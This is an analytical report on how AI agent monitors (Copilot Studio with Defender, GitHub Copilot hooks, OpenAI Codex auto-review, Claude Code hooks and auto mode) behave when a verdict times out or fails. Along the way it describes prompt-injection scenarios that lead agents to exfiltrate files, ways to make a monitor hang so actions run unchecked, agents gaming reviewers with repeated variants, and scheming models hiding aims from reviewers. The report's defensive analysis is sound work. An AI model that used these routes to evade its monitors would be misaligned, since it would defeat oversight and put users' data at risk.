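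CrowdStrike asks the customer to trigger a tool call and look for the event in its console. The event shows that the request reached the monitor, but it could appear even if the verdict arrived after the one-second timeout.

### Microsoft Defender as the monitor

Many customers will connect Microsoft's own monitor, Defender. According to Microsoft, Copilot Studio calls Defender before an agent uses a tool, starts a prepared conversation topic or searches a knowledge source. Defender examines the intent and destination of the action, then allows or blocks it.

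Defender appears to have no more time than its competitors. Miller (2025) writes in *Defender for Cloud Apps Helps Protect Copilot Studio Agents*, an analyst's report on the feature, that Defender gets one second per action, after which the agent proceeds as if the action were approved. Microsoft doesn't mention the limit in its account of how Defender stops attacks or in its setup guide, *Protect your environment in real-time during agent runtime*.

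Microsoft's attack scenarios show where a late answer would matter most. In one, a finance agent automatically processes every message sent to an invoice mailbox. An attacker sends what looks like an invoice, with hidden instructions for the agent to search the company's documents for sensitive information and email the results to the attacker. Defender blocks the search, so the agent never reads the documents.

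If the verdict on the search came too late, Defender would check again when the agent tried to send the email. With the earlier invented figures, a one-second limit stops 58% of harmful actions, so two independent checks would stop about 82% of attacks that need both actions. The gain would be smaller in practice, because the same slowdown can delay both verdicts and the monitor may misjudge the same attack twice.

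In another scenario, an attacker questions a public support chatbot to find out which tools and data it can use. Defender detects the probing and blocks the resulting tool calls. A delay may do less damage in this case, since the attacker needs several exchanges and Defender can use information from the earlier ones. A third attack uses instructions planted in a shared document to make an agent email a confidential file to an outside address. Defender blocks this attack only when the agent tries to send the email, so the file would be sent if the verdict came late.

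Defender's protection also requires two administrators, one in the Defender portal and one in Power Platform, to exchange a web address and an application ID. According to Microsoft, if a separate connection to Microsoft 365 is missing, Defender still blocks suspicious actions but its alerts don't appear in the portal. Security staff would then see no alerts there whether Defender was blocking attacks or missing them.

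A licensing change on 1 July 2026 also made it unclear which customers keep real-time protection for Copilot Studio agents. Microsoft lists it among the features that customers lose on that date unless they have a licence for Agent 365, its newer product for managing agents, but writes on the same page that the protection stays unchanged for customers who continue to use it through Defender for Cloud Apps. If Defender stopped responding for an unlicensed customer while the connection remained in place, the default error setting would let every action run.

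### Microsoft's reasons and the "real-time" label

Microsoft doesn't explain why it treats a missing answer as approval, but it describes two aims that may explain the choice. One is a smooth experience for users. In the launch post, Microsoft promises that a safe action continues "without delay or disruption". Every reviewed action still waits for the monitor, so the limit caps the delay at one second per tool call but doesn't remove it.

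The other aim is to let customers use whatever monitor they like. Microsoft can't guarantee the speed of a service it doesn't run. If the default were to block, an outage at one security company could stop the agents of all its customers, and many of those customers would probably blame Copilot Studio. This is a reasonable case for a fail-open default, especially when a company is trying out a monitor for the first time.

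Neither aim justifies a fixed limit for every agent. The finance agent in Microsoft's scenario starts when an email arrives, with no employee watching the screen. Its owner might accept a ten-second wait for a verdict before the agent sends company documents, but Copilot Studio has no setting that allows this.

Microsoft markets the feature as "real-time protection", although the web address of its launch post contains "near real-time", and Visual Studio Magazine's *Copilot Studio Adds Near Real Time Security Controls for AI Agents* (2025) also used the weaker phrase. "Real-time" is accurate in the everyday sense that the review happens while the agent works. In engineering, a real-time system must deliver its result by a deadline, and a late result may count as a failure. Copilot Studio has a deadline, but it treats a missed one as an approval. *Control 1.8* rightly warns financial firms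 that the one second is a requirement for the security provider, not a level of service that Microsoft guarantees.

The word "protection" needs a similar qualification. Microsoft writes that Defender treats every tool call as a "high-value, high-risk event". This is hard to reconcile with a default that lets the agent carry out the call when Defender is slow. When it announced the Defender integration, Microsoft (2025) told customers they could feel more confident because Defender was monitoring in real time. That confidence is justified only to the extent that Defender's verdicts arrive within a second.

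### No published response times

Outsiders don't know how often verdicts arrive in time. The Copilot Studio guides from CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Zenity give no typical response times or timeout rates, and neither does Microsoft's Defender documentation for the feature. In *Microsoft External Threat Detection*, a developer is sceptical about the one-second limit ("good luck with that") but gives no measurements.

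Without these figures, a customer can't calculate coverage and has to guess which error behaviour to choose. If 99.9% of verdicts arrive in time, blocking the remaining actions would cause little disruption. If only 90% do, blocking the rest would make many agents unusable, and the default would let one action in ten run without a verdict.

Some customers may never choose an error behaviour. Zenity's instructions list the fields to fill in on Microsoft's setup page but leave out the error-behaviour option, so anyone who follows them exactly keeps the fail-open default. CrowdStrike's instructions include the option and label its two values "fail-open" and "fail-closed".

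A company could try to measure coverage from its audit logs, which record every interaction with an external monitor. Microsoft doesn't specify whether the logs distinguish approvals from timeouts. If they don't, the company would have to match the provider's response times against when its agents acted.

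## GitHub Copilot hooks: a crash denies the action, a timeout lets it proceed

GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting company, offers its Copilot coding agent in two forms. Copilot CLI runs in a terminal on a developer's computer. The cloud agent runs unattended on a Linux machine that GitHub destroys when the job ends. A team can add an action monitor to either one by writing a hook. The hook's author sets its time limit, which Copilot Studio customers can't do, but GitHub decides what happens when the limit passes.

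### The preToolUse hook and its 30 seconds

Copilot runs a preToolUse hook before each tool call. The hook receives the tool's name and inputs, and can return "allow", "deny" or "ask". It can also replace the inputs, for example to remove a risky option from a command.

A command hook is a script or program that Copilot starts on the machine where the agent runs. An HTTP hook is a web address to which Copilot sends the same information. GitHub added this option in April 2026 (NewReleases' *github/copilot-cli v1.0.35-0*). On developers' computers, an administrator can also install a machine-wide policy hook that the developer can't edit or switch off.

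Each hook has a 30-second limit unless its author sets a different one. The hooks for one call run in order, so three hooks that all hang would delay the call for 90 seconds at the default limit. GitHub's *Using hooks with Copilot CLI for predictable, policy-compliant execution*, a tutorial for companies, sets a 15-second limit for its sample policy script. According to *GitHub Copilot CLI tips tricks part 4* (Wullems, 2026), GitHub recommends that hooks finish within five seconds.

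In the earlier invented example, where the median review takes 0.8 seconds, fewer than one review in a billion would reach the 30-second limit. A timeout here therefore more likely means that the hook is stuck, perhaps because a server accepted the connection and never replied. That kind of fault can affect every call, so coverage could drop from nearly 100% to zero until someone fixes it.

### What GitHub does when a hook fails

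GitHub documents these rules for preToolUse hooks:

| Problem | Command hook | HTTP hook |
|---|---|---|
| The hook fails | Copilot denies the call | The call proceeds |
| The hook misses the time limit | The call proceeds, even if an administrator installed the hook as policy | The call proceeds |

A command hook fails if it crashes or ends with a non-zero exit code, which signals an error. Copilot then denies the call, even if the script already printed "allow". (Copilot can read hook files written for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which has its own exit-code rules.) An HTTP hook fails if a network error occurs or the server returns a status code outside the 200s, the range that signals success.

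Whether Copilot denies an action can therefore depend on the type of hook. Suppose a company's policy server is overloaded and returns an error. The action proceeds if Copilot contacts the server through an HTTP hook, but Copilot denies it if a command hook contacts the server and exits with an error when the request fails. GitHub advises customers to choose the type that matches their security requirements, but neither type denies an action after a timeout.

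Copilot can also miss a command hook's denial when the hook neither fails nor times out. Copilot expects the script to print a single structured answer. If the script prints a line of debugging text before its "deny", Copilot can't parse the output and continues as if the hook had returned nothing. Because the script ends normally, Copilot doesn't deny the action as it would after a crash.

### What can still stop the action after a timeout

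GitHub writes that after a timeout, the tool call "proceeds through the normal permission flow", which is the set of checks Copilot CLI makes when there is no hook. These include fixed rules, approvals the user gave earlier in the session, automatic approvals and refusals, and finally a question to the user.

Suppose a policy hook forbids commands that delete a database, and it hangs when the agent tries to run one. In an interactive session, the developer sees a warning that the hook timed out and may then have to approve the command. If approval is required, the result resembles escalate-on-timeout, because the action waits for a person to decide.

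The CLI skips that question and runs the command if the developer has already approved such commands for the session or has turned on the "allow all" mode, which the CLI labels "YOLO". Companies can forbid this mode with a setting that GitHub (2026) lists in its changelog for version 1.0.55. Another mode, Assisted Permissions, uses an automated review to approve or deny some requests and asks the user about others. GitHub requires the user's confirmation to run a command outside the CLI's sandbox, even if a hook has approved it.

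In the cloud agent, GitHub grants all tool permissions in advance and shows no permission prompts, so if the hook times out, nothing later in the permission flow can stop the command.

| Situation | Hook returns "ask" | Hook times out |
|---|---|---|
| Interactive session, command not yet approved | The user decides | The user may still have to decide |
| Interactive session, command already approved | The user decides | The command runs |
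| Cloud agent | Copilot denies the command | The command runs |

The cloud agent blocks a command when no person is there to answer, but allows it when the monitor doesn't answer in time. A hook that is unsure and returns "ask" after 29 seconds stops the command, because nobody can respond, but the same command runs if the hook returns nothing within 30 seconds. Copilot CLI also denies "ask" in autopilot, where the agent continues without waiting for the user.

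The later checks can be added to the earlier formula. Let q be the chance that they stop a harmful action whose hook has timed out:

Share of harmful actions stopped = r × F(T) + (1 − F(T)) × q

In the cloud agent, q is zero, which gives the plain fail-open result. If q were one, the result would match fail-closed. In the earlier one-second example, raising q from zero to one half would raise the share stopped from 58% to 76%. In an interactive session, q depends on how carefully developers read permission prompts, and some will probably approve a command because they assume the company's hook has already checked it. The timeout warning helps only if they notice and understand it.

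An HTTP hook in the cloud agent could fail on every call without timing out. By default, the agent's firewall allows connections only to GitHub's and Copilot's addresses. If a company adds a hook that contacts its own policy server but forgets to add a firewall rule, each request ends in a network error. Under the documented rules, every action would run unchecked even though the hook is enabled.

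The temporary machine limits the damage because it disappears after the job, and the same firewall would block an attempt to send files to an unknown server. But the agent still has a copy of the company's code and an access token for Git, the system that stores changes to the code, so it could still make harmful changes.

### A denial that came five seconds late

In spring 2026, a user reported in issue 2893 on Copilot CLI's bug tracker that hooks sometimes failed to block commands. The user had written a hook that had a 10-second time limit but waited 15 seconds before returning "deny". The user then asked the agent to run a command that prints "hi".

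Copilot stopped waiting for the hook after 10 seconds and let the command proceed. It left the hook running, and about five seconds later the hook's log recorded a denial.

In a second test, the user asked for about five commands in one turn. The agent issued all the calls within about a tenth of a second, but their hooks started after 0, 1.5, 4.6, 7.1 and 11.1 seconds. The user concluded that Copilot was running the hooks one at a time, and that the last in the queue were the most likely to time out.

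One user ran these tests on Windows 11 and didn't compare versions. The first result is easy to believe because it matches GitHub's documented rule. The second shows a delay, but whether that delay alone can cause a timeout depends on when the timeout period starts.

If the clock starts with the tool call, time spent in the queue counts toward the limit. With a 10-second limit, the fourth hook would have had 2.9 seconds left when it started, and the fifth would have expired before it began. Under the default limit, at the same average pace, the twelfth simultaneous call would expire before its hook started. If the clock starts with the hook, each hook gets its full 10 seconds, so the queue makes the developer wait longer but never causes a fast hook to time out.

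The second explanation seems more likely. Copilot started the fifth hook after 11.1 seconds, which would have been pointless if the hook's time had already run out. GitHub also says that Copilot kills a hook when it reaches the time limit, and Copilot can kill only a running hook. Neither point is conclusive, because a program may start expired work by mistake and GitHub doesn't specify when the clock starts.

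A better test would use a hook that denies every command immediately, a five-second limit, and enough simultaneous calls to keep some hooks waiting longer than that. If every command were still denied, queueing alone would not be the cause. The test would need an older version of Copilot CLI, because GitHub has since changed how the CLI schedules hooks.

The cause of the delays is also uncertain. The user attributed them to Copilot's scheduling because the hook was a very small Python script. But Windows had to start PowerShell and Python for each hook, and the bug report doesn't time that step separately.

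### How the rule changed during 2026

At first, Copilot treated crashes and timeouts the same way. In March 2026, Wullems wrote that when a hook failed or timed out, Copilot logged the problem and continued. He said this was intentional, because a broken script shouldn't stop a developer's work, but warned that it meant teams had to watch for hook failures themselves.

On 18 May, GitHub's reference page gave the same rule, that failures and timeouts "never block agent execution", with no exception for preToolUse. The user who opened issue 2893 had complained that the documentation didn't specify what happens after a timeout. Either GitHub added the sentence later or the user missed it.

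On 1 June, with version 1.0.57, GitHub changed the rule for crashes. According to GitHub's changelog, errors in preToolUse hooks "now deny the tool call instead of silently allowing execution". The entry doesn't mention timeouts, and neither does the pre-release note in NewReleases' *github/copilot-cli v1.0.57-4*.

The change affects a script in GitHub's tutorial, which includes a rule against a harmless command so that companies can test that blocking works. In the Bash version, this rule calls the function "deny" several lines before the script defines it, so the script stops with an error. Before June, Copilot would have logged the error and run the command. Since version 1.0.57, it should refuse the command, but with a generic message about a hook error instead of the script's explanation. The tutorial's real rules come after the definition and don't have this fault.

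By 26 August, GitHub described crashes and timeouts separately on its reference page and specified that timeouts let the action proceed even for policy hooks. GitHub had therefore documented the general rule by 18 May and added the explicit rule for policy hooks sometime in the next three months.

The user had asked for four changes, and GitHub has since made three of them, though it is unclear whether the bug report prompted any:

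- Copilot now kills a hook that reaches its limit. A later update, which Releasebot's *Copilot CLI Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists under version 1.0.115, also cleans up programs that a hook has started on Windows.
- The documentation now explains what a timeout does.
- Hooks for simultaneous tool calls now run at the same time. GitHub added this to the reference page between 26 August and 25 November.
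- The user also wanted timeouts to deny the action, or at least a setting that would let customers choose. The reference page of 25 November still has no such setting.

Killing the hook makes the logs less misleading, because a killed script can't log a denial that had no effect. But it also removes the late verdict that could have alerted security staff. Copilot now logs which hook timed out, so staff can find the event and examine the command. With an HTTP hook, Copilot can't kill the program on someone else's server, so that server may still log a late denial.

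Running hooks at the same time removes the queue inside Copilot, but if all the hooks contact the same policy server, five requests now arrive together and may queue there instead. GitHub also warns against hooks that depend on the order of calls. For example, a monitor that forbids an agent to send email after it has read a customer file may receive both requests at once and approve the email before recording the read.

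### Whether policy hooks should fail open

GitHub's stated reason is that "a slow or unreachable hook must not silently block tool calls or work". The concern is reasonable because a preToolUse hook can run before every tool call, even one that only reads a file. If timeouts denied the action and a company's policy server stopped responding, every Copilot session that depended on the server would become nearly useless. Developers couldn't switch off the policy hook, so they would have to wait for an administrator.

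Checks can also block work for reasons unrelated to the action. Until an update in November 2026, invalid characters in the name of a developer's terminal program could stop HTTP hooks from running and block tool calls, according to Releasebot. This happened even though, under GitHub's documented rule, actions proceed after an HTTP hook error.

For ordinary hooks, denying the action after a timeout might also backfire. GitHub suggests temporarily switching off hooks that are "slow or noisy", and developers would have more reason to do this if every timeout blocked an action. A hook that lets actions proceed when it times out may therefore protect them better than a strict one they have switched off.

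That argument doesn't apply to policy hooks, because developers can't disable them. GitHub also makes them hard to evade. On Linux and macOS, only the system's administrator account may own or change the hook files. The hooks run outside the sandbox that can confine the agent, and they load before all others. A company that installs a policy hook has presumably decided that some actions must not run without a check, but those actions can still run if the hook hangs.

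An agent might cause such a hang itself, since it runs commands on the same computer as the hook. A large software build could use up the memory the hook needs. Planted instructions could make the agent do this deliberately, with commands that look harmless when the hook reviews them. Langley's objection to fail-open certificate checks would then apply, because the source of the harm could also prevent the check from returning a result.

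GitHub's reason also doesn't explain why timeouts and crashes should differ. The tutorial's sample script needs a small program called jq. On a computer without it, the script exits with an error, and Copilot now refuses every tool call in that project. GitHub accepts this disruption after a crash but not after a timeout. A crash is probably easier to notice and fix, since it happens immediately, often on the first attempt, whereas a server can stop responding months after a successful test. This may justify a different default, but not withholding the choice from administrators.

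Copilot could report that a timeout caused a denial, as it already does for hook errors. The developer also waits just as long whether Copilot runs the action after a timeout or refuses it. If a hook hangs on each of 40 consecutive calls, the waits total 20 minutes under the default limit.

GitHub could instead treat a timed-out policy hook as if it had returned "ask". Under Copilot's existing rules, a developer in an interactive session would then decide whether to allow the action, even for a command approved earlier. The cloud agent doesn't currently support policy hooks, but if GitHub added them, the same rules would make it refuse the action.

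Administrators can build something similar with an internal deadline like the one a Copilot Studio provider could set. A short script can start the real check, wait up to 20 seconds, and return "ask" or "deny" if the check hasn't finished. The same script could contact a policy server in place of an HTTP hook, so that a network error also led to a refusal. The script wouldn't help if the computer were too overloaded to run it, or if Copilot's clock had started long before the script did.

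## OpenAI Codex auto-review: no verdict means no permission

OpenAI's Codex refuses an action if its automated reviewer doesn't answer in time, whereas GitHub Copilot, another coding agent, allows an action when the verdict is missing. Codex needs a verdict for only a small share of tool calls because a sandbox contains the rest, so this rule is less harsh than it would be if the reviewer had to approve every call.

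### A reviewer at the sandbox boundary

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a sandbox that sets what Codex's commands can technically do and an approval policy that sets when Codex must ask before acting. In the default mode, Codex can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run local commands, but it can't reach the network. It must request approval to go beyond these limits.

Codex normally sends approval requests to the user, but with auto-review, which OpenAI released in April 2026, they go to a second Codex agent. OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, lists the requests this reviewer handles: running a command outside the sandbox, reaching a blocked network address, editing files outside the permitted folders, visiting a new website, and using a connected tool that requires approval. The reviewer never sees actions that the sandbox already allows. Turning on auto-review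 changes only who answers the main agent's requests and gives that agent no new permissions.

The reviewer reads the proposed action and a shortened record of the session, but not the main agent's hidden reasoning. According to OpenAI's (2026) account of how it runs Codex internally, the reviewer can approve low-risk actions, as well as high-risk ones that the user has sufficiently authorised.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's own use in which 720 of 10,000 actions needed review. If each review took five seconds (a hypothetical figure), these would take an hour in total, while reviewing all 10,000 actions would take almost 14 hours. Codex can therefore allow a much longer wait per review than a product that checks every tool call.

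### What Codex does when the reviewer fails

OpenAI added the reviewer in March 2026 under the name "guardian". The original code change, *Add guardian approval MVP (#13692)*, lists four cases in which the reviewer fails closed: a timeout, a failure to start, malformed output, and any other review error.

In that code, Codex starts the review and a 90-second timer together. If the timer runs out first, Codex cancels the review and assigns the action a risk score of 100 out of 100. Only actions with a score below 80 may run, so Codex refuses the action after a timeout. A crash or an unreadable answer gets the same score. Codex doesn't retry. The 90 seconds include the time to start the reviewer, so a slow start leaves less time for the review.

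Cancelling the review also prevents a late verdict, as killing a hook does in Copilot.

OpenAI's current documentation doesn't give a time limit or mention a retry, so either may have changed since March. It says that execution continues if the reviewer approves, but doesn't explicitly say that Codex refuses an action after a timeout. Later code changes suggest that Codex still does. In April, OpenAI's developers gave timeouts their own status and described the handling as fail-closed. The same month, rhan-oai (2026), in *[codex-analytics] guardian review TTFT plumbing and emission*, described new review statistics whose tests cover timeouts and other fail-closed cases.

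In an early case, an error in Microsoft's Azure service, which can run OpenAI's models for customers, left a review without a verdict. Codex denied the action, according to Daniel Vaughan's *Guardian Review IDs, Timeouts and Delta Transcripts*, a post on a blog about Codex. OpenAI fixed the cause and kept the rule that Codex denies an action when its review gives no verdict.

A missing reviewer can also block every request to leave the sandbox. Aident's *Codex Auto-Review Model Not Found?*, a software vendor's troubleshooting guide, describes setups in which the main agent works normally but each review fails because the provider doesn't offer the reviewer's model. The original code fell back on the main agent's model so that the reviewer wouldn't become "a blanket deny". Aident's account suggests this fallback no longer covers every setup. A Codex user finds out about the problem at the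 first refusal, unlike a developer whose Copilot HTTP hook can't reach its server.

OpenAI has also reduced how much the reviewer must read. The original code capped the conversation and the tool records at about 10,000 tokens (word fragments) each. Since April, a follow-up review in the same session usually receives only what was added after the previous review. Vaughan writes that resending the whole history had added delay, so the change should make timeouts rarer.

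### Why Codex separates timeouts from denials

At first, Codex gave the agent the same message after a timeout as after a denial. The message said the action posed an unacceptable risk and told the agent not to seek the same result another way. A minute and a half of network trouble could lead the agent to abandon a routine download as dangerous. Daniel Vaughan's *When Guardian Approval Goes Wrong* (2026) describes users who were also misled and searched their security policies for a fault when the problem was a slow connection.

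OpenAI separated timeouts from denials in April 2026. After a denial, Codex passes on the reviewer's reasons and tells the agent to find a materially safer approach or stop and ask the user. After a timeout, it tells the agent that the timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe, so the agent can reasonably make the same request again.

Repeating a request after a timeout doesn't weaken the check, because the action still can't run without approval. If 2% of reviews timed out independently, both attempts would time out only 0.04% of the time. During an outage, though, the second review would probably time out too.

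Repeating a request after a denial is more dangerous. If the reviewer missed one harmful request in ten and judged each request independently, an agent that tried three variants of a harmful command would get at least one approved 27% of the time. This is a good reason to forbid workarounds after a denial and to limit how many denials an agent can receive.

### The limit on repeated denials

Codex stops the agent's current turn (its work on one user message) and warns the user after three consecutive denials or 10 denials in the last 50 reviews. Trębacz and colleagues write that the stop makes an agent less likely to game the reviewer.

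Timeouts probably don't count towards either limit. OpenAI distinguishes timeouts from explicit denials and writes that "any non-denial resets the consecutive-denial counter". On the most natural reading, a timeout therefore resets that counter, though OpenAI doesn't say so directly.

If that reading is right, a slow reviewer weakens the first limit. An agent that kept receiving two denials and then a timeout would never reach three denials in a row. The second limit would stop it at the tenth denial, on the fourteenth review.

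A reviewer that hangs on every request would never trigger the stop. With the original 90-second limit, an agent that made 40 requests would spend an hour waiting. If timeouts counted as denials, Codex would stop the turn after four and a half minutes, but the warning would wrongly suggest that the agent had misbehaved. A separate limit on consecutive timeouts would avoid both problems, but OpenAI doesn't describe one.

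The user can't easily override a reviewer that has stopped responding. The /approve command lets the user authorise one retry of a recently denied action, but that retry goes through the reviewer again. To get an action approved during an outage, the user would have to switch approvals back to manual.

One of Vaughan's diagrams shows timeouts going automatically to a person, which would make the policy escalate-on-timeout. OpenAI's documentation doesn't support this. Codex tells the agent about the timeout, and the agent may then decide to ask the user.

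### OpenAI's test results

In OpenAI's illustrative example of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. With manual approval, the user would have faced 720 prompts. OpenAI warns that the proportions depend on the task and the sandbox settings.

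To measure how often the reviewer refuses requests unnecessarily, Trębacz and colleagues tested it on requests that OpenAI's own users had approved in March 2026. The reviewer, which used GPT-5.4 at a low reasoning setting, approved 99.1% of them. This score doesn't measure how well the reviewer recognises harm, because if a user had carelessly approved a dangerous command, a correct refusal would have lowered the score.

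Real traffic contains too few dangerous actions for a safety test, so they used synthetic and existing test sets:

| Test | Share of harmful cases denied |
|---|---|
| An overeager agent transfers data, weakens security or does something irreversible | 90.3% |
| Planted instructions lead to remote code execution, theft of secrets or uploads to outsiders | 99.3% |
| Planted instructions, with destructive deletions and data tampering included | 90.2% |
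| MonitoringBench (hard version) | 96.1% |

The 99.3% leaves out the categories on which the reviewer did worse. Trębacz and colleagues say that most of the additional misses weren't serious enough to block, and that OpenAI's researchers often agreed with the reviewer. That may be true, but the developers partly regraded their own test after seeing the result. The MonitoringBench figure is also more lenient than it looks, because a session counts as caught if the reviewer rejects any action in it, even if that action isn't the harmful one.

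The 90.3% figure is probably the most relevant to everyday use, because an agent can go too far while trying to be helpful even when there is no attacker. All these results measure recall (r in the earlier formulas). Trębacz and colleagues don't report how long reviews took, how many timed out, or how the tests counted timeouts. OpenAI should be able to calculate coverage, because the statistics rhan-oai describes include each review's timing and reason for failure.

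### What a 2% timeout rate would cost

Suppose 2% of the 720 reviews, or about 14, timed out. The 2% rate is invented, and the example assumes that slow reviews are no more likely than others to involve a harmful action.

| Per 10,000 actions | No timeouts | 2% time out, fail-closed | 2% time out, fail-open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 7 | About 21 | 7 |
| Boundary crossings without a verdict | 0 | 0 | About 14 |
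| Stops to ask the user | 3 | About 9 | 3 |

The last row is calculated as if the agent recovers from timeouts as often as from denials, in four cases out of seven. The agent might recover more often, since it can simply ask again, or less often, since a timeout comes with no explanation to guide it.

Failing closed would triple the number of refusals, and two out of three would happen only because the reviewer was slow. At its normal denial rate of 7 in 720, the reviewer would have denied only about 0.14 of the 14 actions whose reviews timed out, or one for every 70,000 actions the agent takes. Timeouts would therefore make Codex refuse roughly 100 acceptable actions for each one it should refuse.

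Refusing an action when the monitor returns no verdict is a reasonable trade compared with the alternatives. It causes nine interruptions in 10,000 actions, far fewer than the 720 that manual approval would cause. The one action that failing open lets through could upload a company's passwords, while most of the 100 refusals only cause a delay.

The average also leaves out deliberate attacks, to which Langley saw that browsers' certificate checks were vulnerable. Anyone who could slow down a fail-open reviewer could escape the sandbox, whereas slowing down a fail-closed reviewer would only lead to refusals.

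### How the sandbox makes refusal cheaper

A refusal in Codex blocks one step, and the agent can still do everything the sandbox allows. Suppose the agent is fixing a bug and asks to download a software library, but the review times out. It can read the code, write most of the fix and run the existing tests. It might find that a library already on the computer would work instead, or wait until the end to ask the user about the download. In Copilot Studio, by contrast, the agent stops after a block.

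This is fail-closed for the single action but closer to fail-degraded for the whole task, because work continues in a restricted form. OpenAI reports that in its internal use, Codex continues after a denial and finds an acceptable solution in more than half of cases.

Whether an agent can finish its work without permission to leave the sandbox depends on the task. If the user has asked it to publish a new version of a website, it has to act outside the sandbox. An agent that mostly sends emails or changes customer records would have to do so nearly all the time. OpenAI's results therefore don't show that failing closed would cause as little disruption in Copilot Studio.

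A well-chosen boundary also reduces the number of reviews that can time out. OpenAI advises users to make narrow additions to the sandbox for safe, common work instead of teaching the reviewer to approve a stream of routine requests. Users can add a particular scratch folder, or a rule that permits one exact command, such as the one that runs a project's tests. OpenAI's own staff have rules that let Codex view code changes on GitHub without approval, along with a list of permitted internet domains. Codex can check such a rule immediately, much as Firefox checks a certificate against its local list, so it doesn't have to wait for a verdict.

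### When friction leads users to remove the check

The strongest objection to fail-closed is the one that came up with Copilot's hooks, that users may turn a strict check off. OpenAI has some evidence of this from manual approval, where the frequent prompts frustrated people. Trębacz and colleagues report three consequences:

- Some users switched to Full Access mode, in which the sandbox no longer blocks anything.
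- A "sizable minority" of OpenAI's internal users had rules that allowed every command beginning with the word "python". A Python program can delete files or send them over the network, so such a rule opens most of what the sandbox was meant to close. One user had permanently allowed a command that starts a second Codex with its safeguards off.
- Users approved commands they didn't fully understand, because they lacked the expertise or were tired of reviewing.

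Trębacz and colleagues give no percentages for these. The evidence also comes from OpenAI staff, who may be more confident than most users about overriding a safeguard. But if people who work at an AI company write rules this broad, other developers probably do too.

Even a small number of such users could cancel the benefit of failing closed. By the earlier formulas, a reviewer with 90.3% recall and 2% timeouts stops 90.5% of harmful boundary crossings if it fails closed and 88.5% if it fails open. If the extra refusals drove just over 2% of users to Full Access, where nothing would stop those actions, the two policies would protect equally well overall, and fail-open would be safer if more users switched.

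Fourteen extra refusals in 10,000 actions would probably not have that effect. The behaviour OpenAI observed was a response to hundreds of prompts, and auto-review removes nearly all of them. An outage is a more likely trigger, since a developer who gets nothing but refusals all afternoon has an obvious reason to switch to Full Access and may forget to switch back.

Companies can close off that route by having administrators restrict the sandbox modes available to users. OpenAI does this for its own staff, who can choose only a read-only sandbox or one that permits edits in set folders. As with GitHub's policy hooks, this mostly answers the objection. The remaining drawback is lost work, which the company can judge for itself.

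### What auto-review doesn't guarantee

Failing closed only helps when the reviewer gives no verdict. OpenAI reports that even when the reviewer does give one, people and automated attackers in its tests found ways to mislead it into approving commands. OpenAI is working on fixes but doesn't expect a system of this kind to provide firm guarantees.

The reviewer also sees only requests to cross the sandbox boundary. An agent could delete a user's unsaved work in a folder it may edit, or add a security flaw to code that someone later runs elsewhere, without triggering a review. Trębacz and colleagues warn against relying on auto-review to catch scheming, in which a model deliberately hides its aims. Such a model could write a request that looks harmless, or do its damage inside the sandbox. They recommend additional safeguards, including monitoring the model's written reasoning, which the reviewer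 doesn't see.

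## Claude Code: failed checks and handing the decision to a person

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has two kinds of action monitor that treat a missing verdict in opposite ways. If a customer's hook times out, the action normally goes ahead. In auto mode, a second model reviews actions in place of the user, and Claude Code denies an action if that review fails. Claude Code can also hand a decision to the user, in one case with a countdown, so it is a practical example of what escalate-on-timeout requires.

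### Exit codes and time limits in hooks

The simplest Claude Code hooks are scripts that return their result as an exit code. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, 0 means success and 2 blocks the call. Any other code normally counts as a "non-blocking error", so the user sees a notice and the call continues.

This is easy to get wrong because programs conventionally return 1 when they fail. If a policy script crashes, or its path is mistyped in the settings file, Claude Code continues without the check. Copilot now denies the action after a similar crash.

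The default time limits depend on the type of hook:

| Hook type | What performs the check | Default limit | After a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | A script or program | 10 minutes | The call continues |
| HTTP | A web address | 10 minutes | The call continues |
| MCP tool | A tool on a server connected to Claude Code | 10 minutes | The call continues |
| Prompt | One question to a Claude model | 30 seconds | Not named in the timeout rule |
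| Agent | A Claude agent that can read files | 1 minute | Not named in the timeout rule |

Anthropic also writes that for most events, Claude Code still carries out the action when a hook fails or times out. This suggests that prompt and agent hooks fail open too, but a company that relies on them should test whether they do.

As in Copilot, a call that continues still goes through the normal permission checks, which can include auto mode's review. But Anthropic warns customers not to "count on a stalled hook to act as a gate".

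A hook that hung on each of 40 consecutive calls would delay the agent by six hours and 40 minutes, compared with 20 minutes under Copilot's default limit. Queueing is less of a concern because hooks for the same event run at the same time. If more than 12 of them are prompt or agent hooks, the extra ones wait, but each hook's timeout starts only when that hook begins running.

Claude Code blocks the action when either of two kinds of hook times out. One is a callback, a function that a developer writes with Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents. The other is a hook that runs before Claude Code switches models. So by default, a stuck script can prevent a model switch but not a shell command.

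### Making a hook fail closed

Customers can reverse the default for command and HTTP hooks by setting "onFailure" to "block". Claude Code then blocks the tool call if the hook times out, can't start, returns an error or prints an unreadable answer. A Copilot user asked GitHub for the same choice. Claude Code's MCP tool hooks don't have the setting.

Anthropic suggests testing the setting with a hook whose script is missing. If the setting works, Claude Code should refuse even a harmless command that lists files. This test covers only hooks that fail to start, so a company worried about slow checks should also try a script that sleeps past a short time limit.

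On Windows, the default can depend on unrelated software. Without Git Bash, which comes with Git for Windows, some command hooks block the call when they fail or time out. If someone later installs Git for Windows, the same hooks let the call through when they fail or time out. An explicit "block" setting prevents this change.

A script's verdict can also come too late even when the script exits within its time limit. If the script starts the check in the background and exits, Claude Code soon stops reading its output, and a denial that the background process prints after that doesn't block the call.

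### What auto mode does without a verdict

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, explains that frequent approval requests prevent users from starting a large task and walking away. Auto mode removes most of those requests. It has since become the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor.

Claude Code first applies the user's rules, then allows most file reads and edits in the project folder without review. A classifier, which is a model that decides whether to allow or block an action, reviews nearly everything else. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second reasons before deciding. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. This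 makes it harder for the agent's arguments, or instructions planted in tool results, to sway the decision.

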